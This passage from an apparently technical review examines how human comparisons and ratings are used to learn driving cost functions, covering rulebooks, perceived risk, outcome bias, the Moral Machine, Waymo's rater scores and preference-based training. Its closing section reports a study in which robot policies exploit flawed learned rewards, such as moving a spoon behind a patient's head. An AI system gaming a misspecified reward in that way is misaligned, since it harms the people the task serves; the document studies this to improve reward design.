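The other pair resembles the choice between CROSS and SQUEEZE. In one video the car passes much too close to a vehicle on its right, and in the other it strays slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook gives driving on the correct side strict priority over clearance to vehicles, so it ranks the close pass as better, but all 14 annotators chose the car that strayed.

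These are two hand-picked pairs, and some of the five people who chose hitting the pedestrian may have misread the video. Still, people's answers suggest giving strict priority to not hitting a pedestrian, but not to avoiding a brief excursion over the centre line. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring breaches of a higher-priority rule that fall below a threshold learned from data. Wongpiromsarn, a co-author of the study, later built thresholds into rulebooks.

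Other pairs exposed faults in the rules themselves. None of 14 annotators chose a car that changed lanes to keep its distance from pedestrians on the pavement, apparently because they thought it overcautious. The researchers concluded that the required distance might be too large. In another pair, the rule for pedestrians on the road ranked a fast car above a slower one that left less room. The annotators chose the slower car by 33 to 1, which suggests that the required clearance should grow more steeply with speed.

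Even if nobody trains a car on them, comparisons show an engineer which rule to re-examine, although she still has to decide whether the rule or the crowd is wrong. They could also help her order the rules. Fourteen rules form 91 pairs, and each pair can be ranked either way or left unranked, so there are up to 3⁹¹ possible rulebooks, a 44-digit number.

### Why an answer splits down the middle

In 180 of the 1,682 pairs, neither video got more than 60 per cent of the votes. When viewers have to pick one, a 12–12 split doesn't show why the votes were divided. The drives may look so similar that viewers are more or less guessing, or half the viewers may firmly prefer one drive and half the other. Viewers may also see clear differences but be unable to weigh them, like the driver who could not rank hitting a dog against hitting a parked car.

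Researchers could separate these causes by asking more questions. The table shows what they should expect to find.

| Cause of the split | The same viewers answer again | One drive becomes slightly better | Viewers can answer "cannot say" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Many switch | It gains votes | Some do, though "about equal" fits better |
| Disagreement | Few switch | Few switch | Few do |
| Incomparability | Many switch | Little changes | Many do |

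The Bradley–Terry model gives two drives nearly equal scores in three cases that have different consequences for a car. If viewers are guessing because the drives are practically the same, the planner can pick either. If viewers disagree about which drive is better, about half of them will object to whichever one the planner picks. If they cannot rank the drives, the planner's choice will depend on a small difference in cost that nobody endorsed.

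Some noise in people's comparisons is harmful. Helou and colleagues acknowledge that their videos did not always show clearly whether the car had hit something, so an even split may mean only that viewers could not see the most important event in the clip.

Near-ties also make the majority label unreliable. If 55 per cent of all drivers would choose video A, a random sample of 24 would favour B about a quarter of the time and split evenly about one time in seven. So the random forest's 60.9 per cent on these pairs may partly reflect unreliable labels.

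The pairs the rulebook left unranked do not solve the problem, because they show what the experts declined to rank. In most of them, one drive gave too little room on the left and the other gave too little on the right. In one such pair, 11 of 14 annotators chose the drive with more room on the left. They may have cared more about that side, or the breach on the right may have looked smaller.

### Risk as it looks and risk as it is

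Helou and colleagues asked viewers which drive was more reasonable, not which was safer. A viewer can think that changing lanes away from people on the pavement is safer but unnecessary. A cost function learned from her answers will therefore reflect her impatience as well as her view of the danger.

Asking directly about danger removes that ambiguity, but the answers measure perceived risk. In *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 141,628 ratings from 2,164 people. Participants watched six-second clips of an automated car on a simulated motorway, where other vehicles braked hard or merged in front of it, and rated the most dangerous moment of each clip from 0 to 10.

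The researchers then estimated how perceived risk changed within each clip. They assumed that it rises quickly after an event such as braking and fades more slowly. They took the shape of the curves from a separate simulator study, in which people reported risk continuously with a handset. In nine simulator events held back for testing, all from one type of scenario, the estimated curves differed from the reported ones by about 0.3 points on the ten-point scale.

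Two clips had similar estimated peak risk, 5.4 and 5.1, but their averages over the six seconds were 5.4 and 2.8. In the first, the car followed another closely throughout, a danger that time to collision can miss entirely. In the second, the car in front braked suddenly and the risk soon passed. A viewer who judges a clip by its worst moment will find the two about equally risky, while one who adds up the risk over time will find the first about twice as bad. Most learned cost functions assume that people add up the risk. The study does not show how people judge clips by default, because its instructions told them to rate the worst moment.

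He and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict the curves from the vehicles' movements. At medium risk, cues such as closing speed and the braking needed to avoid a crash accounted for 43 per cent of the network's reliance on its inputs when perceived risk was steady, and 58 per cent when it was rising. A cost function with fixed weights may therefore fit people's impressions poorly, even with the right features. But the study did not compare perceived risk with actual risk, so it cannot show whether people rated the more dangerous clips higher.

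Video also leaves out the feeling of being in the car. Helou and colleagues note that it was hard to judge comfort or speed from their videos. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) reports an experiment in which 32 people experienced a calm and a more dynamic style of automated driving in a simulator. Their continuous ratings showed discomfort during cornering and braking, followed by relief, and the dynamic style caused more discomfort. *Balancing comfort and efficiency* (2026) describes a more realistic design, in which a real automated car drove 41 passengers around a test track and braked at three different rates.

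In the simulator, fear was never the dominant expression on the participants' faces, even when they reported feeling at risk. This is a problem for any system that infers passengers' preferences from their facial expressions. Skin conductance, combined with the vehicle's motion, predicted reported risk better than facial expression did.

People's feelings about road safety can also be wrong. In *Cars overtaking cyclists on different urban road types*, Von Stülpnagel, Hologa and Riach asked people how safely they expected cars to pass cyclists on various streets. The answers did not match the passing distances that researchers had observed on roads of the same types.

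Perceived risk can matter even when the perception is wrong. A pedestrian who jumps back from a car that would have stopped anyway is still frightened. One of the 14 rules covers this case by requiring the car to slow down enough to show that it has detected someone in its path. A designer can add fear to the cost function as a separate term, but people's impressions can't replace evidence about how often the car would hit someone.

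### Judging the luck instead of the decision

Suppose one in 1,000 overtakes on a blind bend ends in a crash. Viewers who judge each clip only by what it shows will prefer the overtake to waiting in 999 clips out of 1,000. If the cost function takes only the manoeuvre as input, not its outcome, fitting a Bradley–Terry model to these preferences will give overtaking a cost about 6.9 lower than waiting. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not correct this error.

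Knox and colleagues suspected that people can judge either the decision or its outcome. Experiments outside driving show that the outcome strongly influences how people judge the decision. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) gave 692 people a description of a heart patient considering an operation that kills 8 per cent of those who have it. Some read that the operation succeeded and others that it failed. Both groups knew the odds, but those who read that it succeeded rated the decision to operate 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher. The gap was still 0.64 standard deviations among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

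Experts show the effect too. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee doctors scored diagnostic decisions from 1 to 10. They gave an average score of 6.26 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly, although the cases were otherwise identical.

In driving, how much a bad outcome changes people's judgements may depend on the manoeuvre. In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019) ran two experiments, with a total of 1,638 participants, about an automated car that could either stay in its lane and brake or swerve, and might hit someone either way. A collision affected people's judgements of staying in lane less than their judgements of swerving. A cost learned from recorded crashes could therefore penalise swerving too heavily compared with braking, even where swerving was the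 better choice given the risks.

The obvious remedy for outcome bias is to stop the video before the outcome. Xiang, Zhang and Yan (2025), in *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving*, did this with 40 real videos of automated cars that braked abruptly, drifted out of lane or made similar mistakes. One group saw each video cut 0.4 seconds before the mishap, and another saw the whole video. Riskiness ratings averaged 4.01 out of 7 for the cut videos and 4.61 for the full ones. The full videos also showed more of the car's bad driving, so outcome bias doesn't explain the whole gap.

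Hiding the outcome may keep viewers from judging luck, but they may then miss the danger. Only 61 of the 189 responses to the cut videos predicted any mishap. Ratings of riskiness also tracked the severity of a possible accident much more closely than its likelihood.

Telling viewers the odds may work better. When Meder and colleagues gave participants the probability of each collision, the participants' preferences changed considerably with those probabilities. Participants tended to favour staying in lane and braking even when swerving had the lower expected loss, so they were not simply minimising expected harm, but their answers did contain information about risk. Someone still has to estimate the probabilities, which viewers' comparisons cannot supply.

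### Who gives the answers

Real road users, like those in the earlier example, judge the same overtaking manoeuvre differently. *Drivers' and cyclists' safety perceptions in overtaking maneuvers* (Rasch, Moll and colleagues, 2022) found that drivers' sense of safety depended on whether there was oncoming traffic and how soon it would arrive, while cyclists' depended on the clearance and speed of the overtaking car. Asking only drivers would tend to make CROSS look dangerous, and asking only cyclists would do the same for SQUEEZE.

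Helou and colleagues recruited only experienced drivers, which makes sense for judging whether a manoeuvre is reasonable. But this excluded people who had never driven from helping to decide how close a car may pass to people on the pavement. The 14 annotators who disliked the cautious lane change may have been right, but a parent pushing a pram might have disagreed with them.

Experts know more about stopping distances and blind spots, and a company can train them to apply a common standard. Waymo, for example, uses human raters, whose work the next section describes. But the experts who wrote the rulebook were outvoted 14 to nil on straying over the centre line, and experienced people can still judge by results, as the medical supervisors did. Expertise also doesn't determine how much delay a passenger should accept to avoid frightening a cyclist.

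The wider public may hold driverless cars to a different standard. According to the review in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026), people do not accept automated driving just because it is as safe as human driving, and want it to be substantially safer. Most also think they drive better than average, so they are not impressed by a promise that a car will be safer than the average driver. *Humans, machines, and double standards?* found that people generally judged the same action in a crash dilemma more permissible when a human driver took it than when an autonomous vehicle did. A viewer's choice between two videos may therefore depend on whether she thinks a human is driving.

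Pooling everyone's answers hides these differences without resolving them. A designer who collects answers separately from people inside and outside the car can at least see where the two groups disagree. Passengers can choose another taxi, but pedestrians can't choose which cars drive past them, so there is also a good case for letting the people who bear a risk help set its limit, and for using passengers' comparisons only within that limit.

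### Millions of votes about unavoidable crashes

The best-known comparisons about automated cars come from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a car with failed brakes should hit, a situation most drivers never face. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used 18,254,285 of these choices from 1,303,778 people, about 14 each. It described each option by 22 features, including whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and the number of each type, such as pregnant women, male athletes and dogs. From these choices it learned a model of each voter's preferences, then combined the models to make new decisions.

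The results concern who should be hit once a crash is certain, whereas ordinary planning is mostly about keeping crashes unlikely. A vote on whether to spare a doctor or an athlete does not show how much room a car should leave either of them. Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues argue in a 2025 paper on "low-stakes traffic vignettes" that everyday traffic decisions have received too little attention by comparison (announced by North Carolina State University, 2025).

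Some of the preferences in this forced-choice data may also be weaker than they look, or may not exist. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) notes that many participants took a neutral option when researchers offered one in similar dilemmas.

Averaging voters' weights raises a different problem, which *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) examines. Suppose the options differ in only one feature, and 70 per cent of voters give it a weight of +1 while the other 30 per cent give it −1. The average weight is +0.4, so the car chooses the majority's preferred option in every case rather than in 70 per cent of them.

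Other critics object to using votes as a moral standard at all. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that the Moral Machine experiment was meant to describe people's preferences, and that using it to test whether an algorithm behaves morally treats those preferences as a moral standard. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that preferences may rest on prejudice, and that combining them does not turn them into ethical reasons. According to *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023), the preferences in the Moral Machine also directly contradicted guidelines from Germany's ethics commission on automated driving.

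*The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* accepts the experiment's limits but argues that regulators should still take public moral preferences into account. Defenders do not claim that the votes should program a car. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the experiment's designers, and colleagues have argued that the dilemmas represent conflicts that appear in accident statistics. Deploying a fleet that harms fewer people overall but more pedestrians involves a choice between groups, even if none of its cars ever has to choose a victim. This is a good reason to ask the public how risk should be distributed, though a question about injury rates would do that more directly than one about failed brakes.

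## Human judgement in the training and grading of current driving systems

The driverless-taxi company Waymo uses trained raters to judge driving plans for rare situations, such as a scooter falling over in front of the car or a flock of birds settling on the road. These situations are much more realistic than having to choose whom to hit. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the public dataset built around these ratings. It contains 4,021 recorded segments from situations that make up less than 0.03 per cent of driving. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of logs, automatic rules picked out about 0.1 per cent of the distance, and human reviewers kept 30 per cent of that.

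Xu and colleagues used human raters partly because PDMS, the formula behind NAVSIM's grades, is hard to apply to such situations. It requires the position and later path of everything the car might hit, which are difficult to supply for a flock of birds. It also heavily penalises leaving the drivable area, although a driver may reasonably put two wheels on the verge to avoid a crash.

### Ten points minus deductions

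For each segment, a rater finds the moment when the car has to make an important decision. A prediction model generates up to 64 ways of driving the next five seconds, and software narrows these to a varied set, usually fewer than 12. The rater picks three, at least one of which must be good driving, and scores each from 0 to 10.

Waymo calls the results "preference labels", but they are ratings. The rater starts each trajectory at 10 and subtracts points for faults.

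| Fault | Deduction |
|---|---|
| Collision, near miss or other danger | 2 |
| Breach of traffic law | 2 |
| Late reaction | 2 |
| Needless, sudden or overcautious braking | 1 |
| Inefficient progress | 1 |

These deductions reintroduce weights, and the weights are rather odd. A car that brakes needlessly and dawdles loses as many points as one that nearly hits somebody. In the cyclist example, a rater might give CROSS 10, take 2 points off SQUEEZE for a near miss, and take 1 point off WAIT for inefficiency. If WAIT also involved needless braking, it would tie with SQUEEZE at 8. The deduction for each type of fault is the same however severe the fault is, so a near miss at 60 cm loses as many points as one at 5 cm.

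By the written rules, a trajectory whose only fault is a collision would score 8, which is above the 6 that Waymo regards as the lowest score for a safe and feasible trajectory. Raters may deduct more when several faults coincide, and they presumably do so for collisions, since many of the lowest-ranked trajectories score below 6. Raters decide the size of the extra deduction, and it probably matters more than anything in the table.

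Fixed deductions should make raters more consistent. Because the list is published, outsiders can also see what Waymo told the raters to value, which a plain question such as "which is safer?" would not show them. This matters because, as *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, warns, preference labels depend on the instructions given to raters and on how the scenario is framed.

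The raters can also step through the recording to see how each candidate trajectory would have fared against the later movements of other road users. This helps them spot collisions, but it also invites outcome bias. For instance, they may approve of a candidate that overtakes on a blind bend because the recording shows an empty road beyond it. The recorded road users also don't react to the candidate, so a cyclist who would have swerved at a close pass carries on in a straight line.

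### From three ratings to a score

A new driving system will rarely produce exactly one of the three rated trajectories, so Waymo needs a way to grade plans that nobody has rated. Its rater feedback score compares the plan with each rated trajectory at two moments, 3 and 5 seconds ahead. If the plan is close enough, it receives that trajectory's rating. Otherwise the rating shrinks:

score = s × 0.1^max(e − 1, 0)

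Here s is the rating, and e is the larger of two ratios, the plan's error along the road divided by its tolerance and the plan's error to the side divided by its tolerance. At 3 seconds the tolerances are 4 m along the road and 1 m to the side, and at 5 seconds they are 7.2 m and 1.8 m. These apply at starting speeds of 11 m/s (about 25 mph) or more and fall to half at walking pace. The scorer takes the best match at each of these times, averages the two results, and raises the average to 4 if it is lower.

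Suppose a plan's best match is a trajectory rated 8, but the plan runs ahead of it.

| Time | Error along the road | Tolerance | Multiplier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 6 m | 4 m | 0.1^0.5 = 0.32 | 2.5 |
| 5 s | 12 m | 7.2 m | 0.1^0.67 = 0.22 | 1.7 |

The average is 2.1, and the floor raises it to 4. If the car had dropped back to within 7.2 m by the fifth second, it would have scored 2.5 and 8, for an average of 5.3. *NTR* (2026), which presents a driving system tested on this benchmark, instead describes applying the floor before averaging, which would give the second plan (4 + 8)/2 = 6. The discrepancy shouldn't affect the public ranking, because Waymo scores the hidden test set itself.

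The floor gives very different plans the same score. In one of Waymo's examples, the rated trajectories either keep to the lane or change lanes, and a plan that drives fast between the two gets a 4. A plan that copies a trajectory the raters gave 2 also gets a 4, and so does a sensible manoeuvre that resembles none of the three rated ones. A developer can't tell from a 4 whether the plan was dangerous or just unlike the rated trajectories.

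The tolerances can also let a dangerous plan score well. Consider two overtakes at the same speed, one leaving a cyclist 1.5 m and the other 0.6 m. The 0.9 m sideways difference is within the tolerance at both moments if the car starts at 11 m/s or more. If raters gave the wide pass 10, a plan that makes the close pass would also score 10. *NTR* and *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), a report on a driving model from the Qwen team, both say that a plan gets the rating of the closest trajectory instead of the best one within reach. Under that rule, the close pass would get its own lower rating, but only if it was among the three trajectories the rater picked. The car's position between the third and fifth seconds never affects the score.

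The score is still useful because it catches gross mistakes, such as turning right where every rated trajectory turns left, and many mistakes in rare situations are of this kind. But it is too coarse to enforce a minimum clearance, which needs a separate constraint.

Waymo's validation of the score is fairly weak, because it shows only that the score goes up with changes that ought to help. Xu and colleagues started with a simple model that scored 7.14 on an internal test. Training it on the rare situations raised this to 7.22, adding more cameras raised it to 7.30, and letting the model generate several plans raised it to 7.39. A stronger test would be to have raters judge the models' own plans and check whether the formula had predicted their ratings.

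### Training on the ratings

Before Waymo introduced the score, researchers usually graded a plan by its average distance from the recorded car's path. Xu and colleagues found only a mild relation between the two measures across 19 systems submitted to Waymo's benchmark. WayNet was among the closest to the recorded paths but had a much lower rater score than most others. HMVLM strayed further than many but ranked near the top by rater score. One would expect this if there is often more than one good way to drive through a situation.

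The choice of measure matters more once developers train on it. Two of the submitted systems, Poutine and AutoVLA, build on the same language model and use reinforcement learning. Poutine was rewarded according to the rater score and scored 7.99, while AutoVLA was rewarded for staying close to the recorded path and scored 7.56. Xu and colleagues consider the reward the main reason the two gained different amounts from reinforcement learning. However, the systems also used different training data and written explanations of driving decisions, so the gap of 0.43 can't all be credited to human judgement.

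*Qwen-Drive-1.0* allows a cleaner comparison because it reports the same model before and after reinforcement learning. The reward included the rater score on Waymo's 479 validation segments, the only segments with published ratings.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Validation segments, used in training | 7.95 | 8.45 |
| Hidden test segments | 7.78 | 7.91 |

About a quarter of the improvement carried over to new situations. The trained model outscored the recorded human driver, who got 8.13, on the validation segments, but the Qwen team rightly does not conclude that it drives better than a human. The 479 segments have three ratings each, 1,437 in all, and a model with billions of parameters can learn a good deal about those particular segments.

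The team also rewarded the model for staying near the recorded path. Without this reward, the validation score rose further, to 8.68, but the average distance from the recorded path over five seconds was 2.24 m instead of 1.27 m. The team kept the reward to limit this deviation. This is a reasonable precaution when the ratings cover so few trajectories, although it brings back the measure that the ratings were supposed to improve on.

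The Qwen team had the model drive continuously in a simulator. After reinforcement learning, the car left the road in 12 per cent of scenarios, down from 24 per cent, but it made less progress. Close encounters with other road users rose from 38 to 41 per cent, while those that were the car's fault fell from 12 to 11 per cent. The training combined the rater score with PDMS and distance from recorded paths, so these changes don't show what the human ratings contributed.

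In October 2026 the best published result on the hidden test was 8.135, from Seo and Joa's *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026). The next best was 8.079, and Poutine had fallen to fifth. Seo and Joa used an existing model, Alpamayo 1.5, which writes out its reasoning before it plans. The reasoning is often wrong. They left the model unchanged and added a small controller that adjusts how strongly the reasoning influences the plan. They trained the controller on the rater scores of 120 validation frames. On the other 358 frames with usable scores, it raised the average from 8.24 to 8.30.

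Most of that result comes from the underlying model, whose developers trained it on a different vehicle with different cameras. A system can evidently match Waymo's raters quite well without much training on their ratings. The lead over second place is also small in terms of safety. If all 1,505 test segments counted equally, 21 plans dropping from 8 to the floor of 4 would wipe it out. (The official score averages 11 categories of situation, so the exact number depends on where the failures occur.)

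### Pairs that no person compared

Waymo's ratings come from people, but in DriveDPO, the system by Shang and colleagues, a formula chooses between the trajectories in each pair. People contribute only the recorded drives that the system imitates.

The system chooses among 8,192 standard trajectories, which Shang and colleagues obtained by grouping similar human drives. In the first stage of training, it learns to favour trajectories with a high value of

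0.1 × log(similarity to the human path) + 1.0 × log(PDMS)

The logarithm heavily penalizes a low PDMS, and a PDMS of zero rules a trajectory out. In the second stage, the policy draws 1,024 candidates for each scene. The candidate with the highest combined value becomes the preferred member of a pair, and the rejected member is the one closest to the human path among those with a PDMS below 0.3. Training on these pairs teaches the policy to tell a good trajectory from one that looks human but scores badly.

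This choice of pairs seems to work well on its own terms. The figures below are scores out of 100.

| Training signal | No at-fault collision | Staying in the drivable area | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human paths only | 97.6 | 91.2 | 77.5 | 82.5 |
| PDMS only | 95.3 | 97.3 | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| Both | 97.9 | 97.3 | 84.0 | 88.8 |
| Both, followed by pairs | 98.5 | 98.1 | 84.3 | 90.0 |

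Adding the pairs raised PDMS by 1.2 points. When Shang and colleagues instead rejected whichever candidate had the lowest combined value, the gain was only 0.5 points, presumably because such trajectories are so bad that the policy learns little from rejecting them. The policy in the second row, trained on PDMS alone, made the most progress, but it had more collisions and a lower PDMS than one that also imitated people. Human paths apparently reflect some caution that improves even the PDMS.

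The formula's omissions carry over to the pairs. The first version of PDMS ignores traffic lights, so a plan that runs a red light without hitting anything can't be rejected for doing so. The formula also has no term for clearance, so SQUEEZE gets full marks for safety if it touches nobody and passes the time-to-collision check. It can then never be the rejected trajectory and could be the preferred one. Similarity to the human path may still lead the policy away from SQUEEZE, but only if the recorded driver left more room. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that the design of the rules and the precision of the simulator limit their preference pairs.

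Readers therefore have to check where a "preference" or a "learned reward" comes from. *Trajectory Evaluation via Rollout-Free World Model for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists the supervision for both DriveDPO and its own system as "Human & Rule". For DriveDPO, "human" means a recorded drive. *DriveReward* (2026) trains a vision-language model to predict PDMS and uses the prediction as a reward. According to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, IRL-VLA does something similar with the second version of the PDMS formula. Such a model is a learned cost in that a network produces the number, but the network has learned to approximate an explicit cost function. This can save computation, but it can't correct the formula's definition of safe driving.

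### Teaching a car to be aggressive

Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, come closer to learning what people want. Several of them work at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. They start from the premise that a model trained to imitate everyone drives like the average person, which suits neither cautious nor impatient drivers.

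The researchers first tried having people label driving styles by hand, but this was too slow. They then turned to takeovers, the moments when a human driver takes control from the automated system. They sorted the takeovers into six classes, including "too aggressive" and "too conservative", and used them to find similar situations in a much larger collection of drives. They used rules to pick out the key frames, and people checked a random sample. The resulting set of 4,489 clips shows aggressive human driving.

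In training, the model generates eight trajectories for each scene. A trajectory receives a higher reward the closer it is, on average and at its end point, to the aggressive driver's. The human feedback thus consists of demonstrations that the researchers selected for their driving style, and no person compares trajectories at this stage.

In the evaluation, five professional annotators compared plans from the original model and a retrained model on 199 clips. Without knowing which model had produced each plan, they chose the one that better fitted the aggressive style or called it a tie. They judged the model retrained by reinforcement learning better than or equal to the original in 75 per cent of cases, compared with 65 per cent for a model trained only to imitate the aggressive drives. These percentages include ties, so a model identical to the original would have scored 100 per cent.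 The researchers had also selected clips in which the original model departed most from the desired style.

They explain that they asked people because overtaking a cyclist is more aggressive than following one, but distance from the recorded path is a poor way to detect the difference. A plan can overtake as the driver did and still be far from the recorded path because it is faster or slower. Yet their reward measures exactly that distance. The annotators' pairwise choices would have been a more direct training signal, though a much more expensive one.

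One example from Li, Ren and colleagues is close to the choice between WAIT and CROSS. The original model stays behind vulnerable road users, with a parked vehicle ahead and another vehicle in the oncoming lane. After training, the model plans to use the oncoming lane to get past. Li, Ren and colleagues describe this plan as more aggressive and more efficient, and perhaps an attentive driver would do the same. But the annotators judged style, and the reward contains no term for safety. The paper reports a PDMS of 94.0 on NAVSIM for the trajectory model, with the best of 100 candidates selected. For the version tuned on aggressive drives, it reports distances, variety and the annotators' choices, but none of these measures whether the car would hit people more often. Shang and colleagues make much the same criticism.

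An earlier project, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Realistic Traffic Simulation* (2023), trained on people's preferences to make simulated traffic more lifelike, so that developers could test automated vehicles against it. Mistakes matter less there than in training the automated vehicle itself, because a badly trained simulated car can't hurt anyone directly.

### Learning from a supervisor who takes over

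A takeover contains more information than a style label. When a supervisor grabs the wheel, she indicates that the car was about to do something unacceptable, which is a kind of safety label. Her driving after that is a demonstration. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) combine the label and the demonstration into comparisons.

In their driving simulator, the car proposes an action once a second, and the program predicts where the car will go if it repeats that action for the next ten steps, each a tenth of a second long. The program draws the predicted path on the screen as a row of dots. If the path leads into another vehicle or off the road, the supervisor takes over with a gamepad. The dots let her step in before the car is in danger, without guessing what it will do.

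But if the supervisor always intervenes early, the training data contain few examples of what to do when danger is close, and the car may later get that close when driving alone. Cai and colleagues fill this gap using the car's predicted path. Suppose the car is drifting towards a cyclist on its right and the supervisor steers left. The algorithm records that she prefers steering left to drifting right, both at that moment and at each of the next four predicted positions, which the car never reached.

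The loss for each comparison is the direct preference optimisation loss without the reference policy. It falls as the policy makes the supervisor's action more likely relative to the car's rejected one. A second term trains the policy to copy the supervisor's actions where she took over.

The comparisons at predicted positions are guesses, since the supervisor never saw the car in those positions. Steering left is probably still right 0.4 seconds later. Several seconds later, the same action could take the car across the road. Cai and colleagues prove that the policy's shortfall from the human's performance is at most of the order of

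√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist

where ε is the remaining training error, δ_pref measures how wrong the guessed comparisons are, and δ_dist measures how far the situations in the comparisons differ from those the car actually gets into. Looking further ahead reduces δ_dist but increases δ_pref. In the experiments the best compromise was four steps, and performance declined with longer horizons.

With real human supervision, training took 10,000 steps and about 12 minutes. The researchers then tested the car without supervision on new roads.

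| Method | Steps driven by the human | Success rate on new roads |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive preference learning | 2,900 | 76% |
| Proxy value propagation | 4,900 | 46% |
| Thrifty-DAgger | 3,200 | 45% |
| Plain imitation of a human driver | 20,000 | 0% |

The human expert succeeded 95 per cent of the time. The new method needed less human driving than its rivals and closed much of the gap with the expert, but the car still failed on about a quarter of its trips. A real test vehicle would need a far better record before anyone removed the supervisor.

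In further tests, a trained program took the place of the human supervisor. The full method succeeded 81 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent when the car learned only by copying the supervisor and 4 per cent when it learned only from the comparisons. The comparison loss depends only on the ratio between the likelihoods of the two actions compared, so a policy can do well on it while favouring a third action that the supervisor would never take. Copying the supervisor's actions helps to prevent this. Replacing the car's rejected action with a random one cut the success rate to 38 per cent, so the comparisons helped largely because they identified the particular mistakes the car was about to make.

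A simple formula that predicted the car's motion and assumed all other traffic stood still had a success rate of 78 per cent, almost as high as the full simulator's. The assumption is tolerable over the one second that the method looks ahead. On a real road it would be least reliable when a pedestrian steps out or an oncoming car speeds up, which is when a supervisor most needs a warning.

Cai and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation, and they acknowledge that their method assumes the supervisor always knows and performs the best action. Li Auto's takeovers suggest another difficulty, because some of its drivers took control when they found the system too conservative. If a driver behind a cyclist gets impatient and pulls out, Cai and colleagues' algorithm would record that she prefers overtaking to waiting, both at that moment and at the next four predicted positions, just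 as if she had taken over to prevent a collision. A developer who wants to learn about safety from takeovers therefore has to find out why each one happened, for instance by asking the driver afterwards, and exclude those made out of impatience from the safety data.

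## Whether a learned cost holds beyond the comparisons it came from

The rare situations that Waymo's raters judge make up less than 0.03 per cent of driving. If a developer drew 10,000 comparisons at random from ordinary traffic, about three would show such a situation, and there is a 5 per cent chance that none would. If these situations came in ten equally common kinds, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a bus, the sample would miss any given kind about three times in four. Collecting 1,000 comparisons of rare situations this way would take more than 3 million comparisons in total, or about 6,500 hours of rating at 7 seconds each.

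Developers search for rare situations, and each search method distorts the sample. Mining recorded drives finds only what the search rules describe. One set of corner cases used in *When the Score Becomes the Target* consists of scenes where a particular planner had failed, so it leaves out dangers that this planner handled well. Mining also makes emergencies more common in the sample than on the road. In an emergency the better choice is usually to brake hard, so a simple cost function fitted mostly to emergencies may favour hard braking even on an empty road.

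Simulation can supply any number of near misses, but the other road users in it follow a program or an old recording. If simulated pedestrians never jump back from a car, viewers will be judging only near misses in which pedestrians don't react that way.

An algorithm that picks informative questions needs fewer answers, but it can only choose between its candidate cost functions. If none of them includes whether an oncoming motorist has seen the car, the algorithm won't select questions to test whether that matters. Ni and colleagues add that questions chosen for their uncertainty can be hard to answer, for instance when a robot barely moves in one of the clips. They prefer clips with plenty of movement, which suits a robot arm, but in driving this would tend to exclude clips of a car standing still to let someone cross.

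### When slow cars were always the preferred ones

Even a large set of comparisons may not show which cost function is right. Suppose a developer collects clips of cars passing cyclists, in which the careful drivers slowed down and also left more room. In every pair, the preferred car was 5 m/s slower and its shortfall in clearance was 0.5 m smaller. One cost function adds 4 per metre of shortfall and nothing for speed, while another adds 0.4 per m/s of speed and nothing for shortfall. Both put the two cars in each pair 2.0 apart, so they fit all the answers equally well, including those for held-out comparisons from the same collection.

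They disagree about a car that passes slowly and too close:

| | Cost based on clearance | Cost based on speed |
|---|---|---|
| CROSS at 12 m/s, full clearance | 0 | 4.8 |
| SQUEEZE at 6 m/s, 0.9 m too close | 3.6 | 2.4 |

The second cost function makes the car brush past the cyclist at 0.6 m. It also rates crawling along a motorway at 10 m/s as much safer than keeping up with the traffic. Learning algorithms often break ties by keeping the weights small, which is no help here. With these units, that rule gives a weight of about 0.4 to speed and 0.04 to clearance, simply because speeds are bigger numbers. (Speed does matter to a cyclist, so the right cost presumably charges for both, but these comparisons cannot show how much.)

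More pairs of the same kind would not help tell the costs apart, but one pair in which the faster car leaves more room would help a great deal. If a viewer prefers CROSS in the table, her answer favours the clearance-based cost by about 12 to 1.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) made the first systematic study of this failure in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They use "reward misidentification" for cases where a learned reward predicts held-out comparisons well, but a policy trained on it behaves badly. For each of three robot tasks, they trained a neural network on 52,326 simulated comparisons and ensured it could observe everything the true reward depended on.

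| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted correctly | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Each failed policy earned more of the learned reward than the successful one did, so the training algorithm did not cause the failures. In nearly all the training examples for the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a lower signed distance, which keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon behind the patient's head.

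Results were worse when a relevant quantity was hidden. When the network could not observe the food, feeding success fell from 97 to 4 per cent, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth without keeping the food on it. A policy trained on the true reward also could not observe the food, but it succeeded 99 per cent of the time. A cost learned from positions and speeds has the same problem with the driver at the side road, who also checks whether a motorist has seen her.

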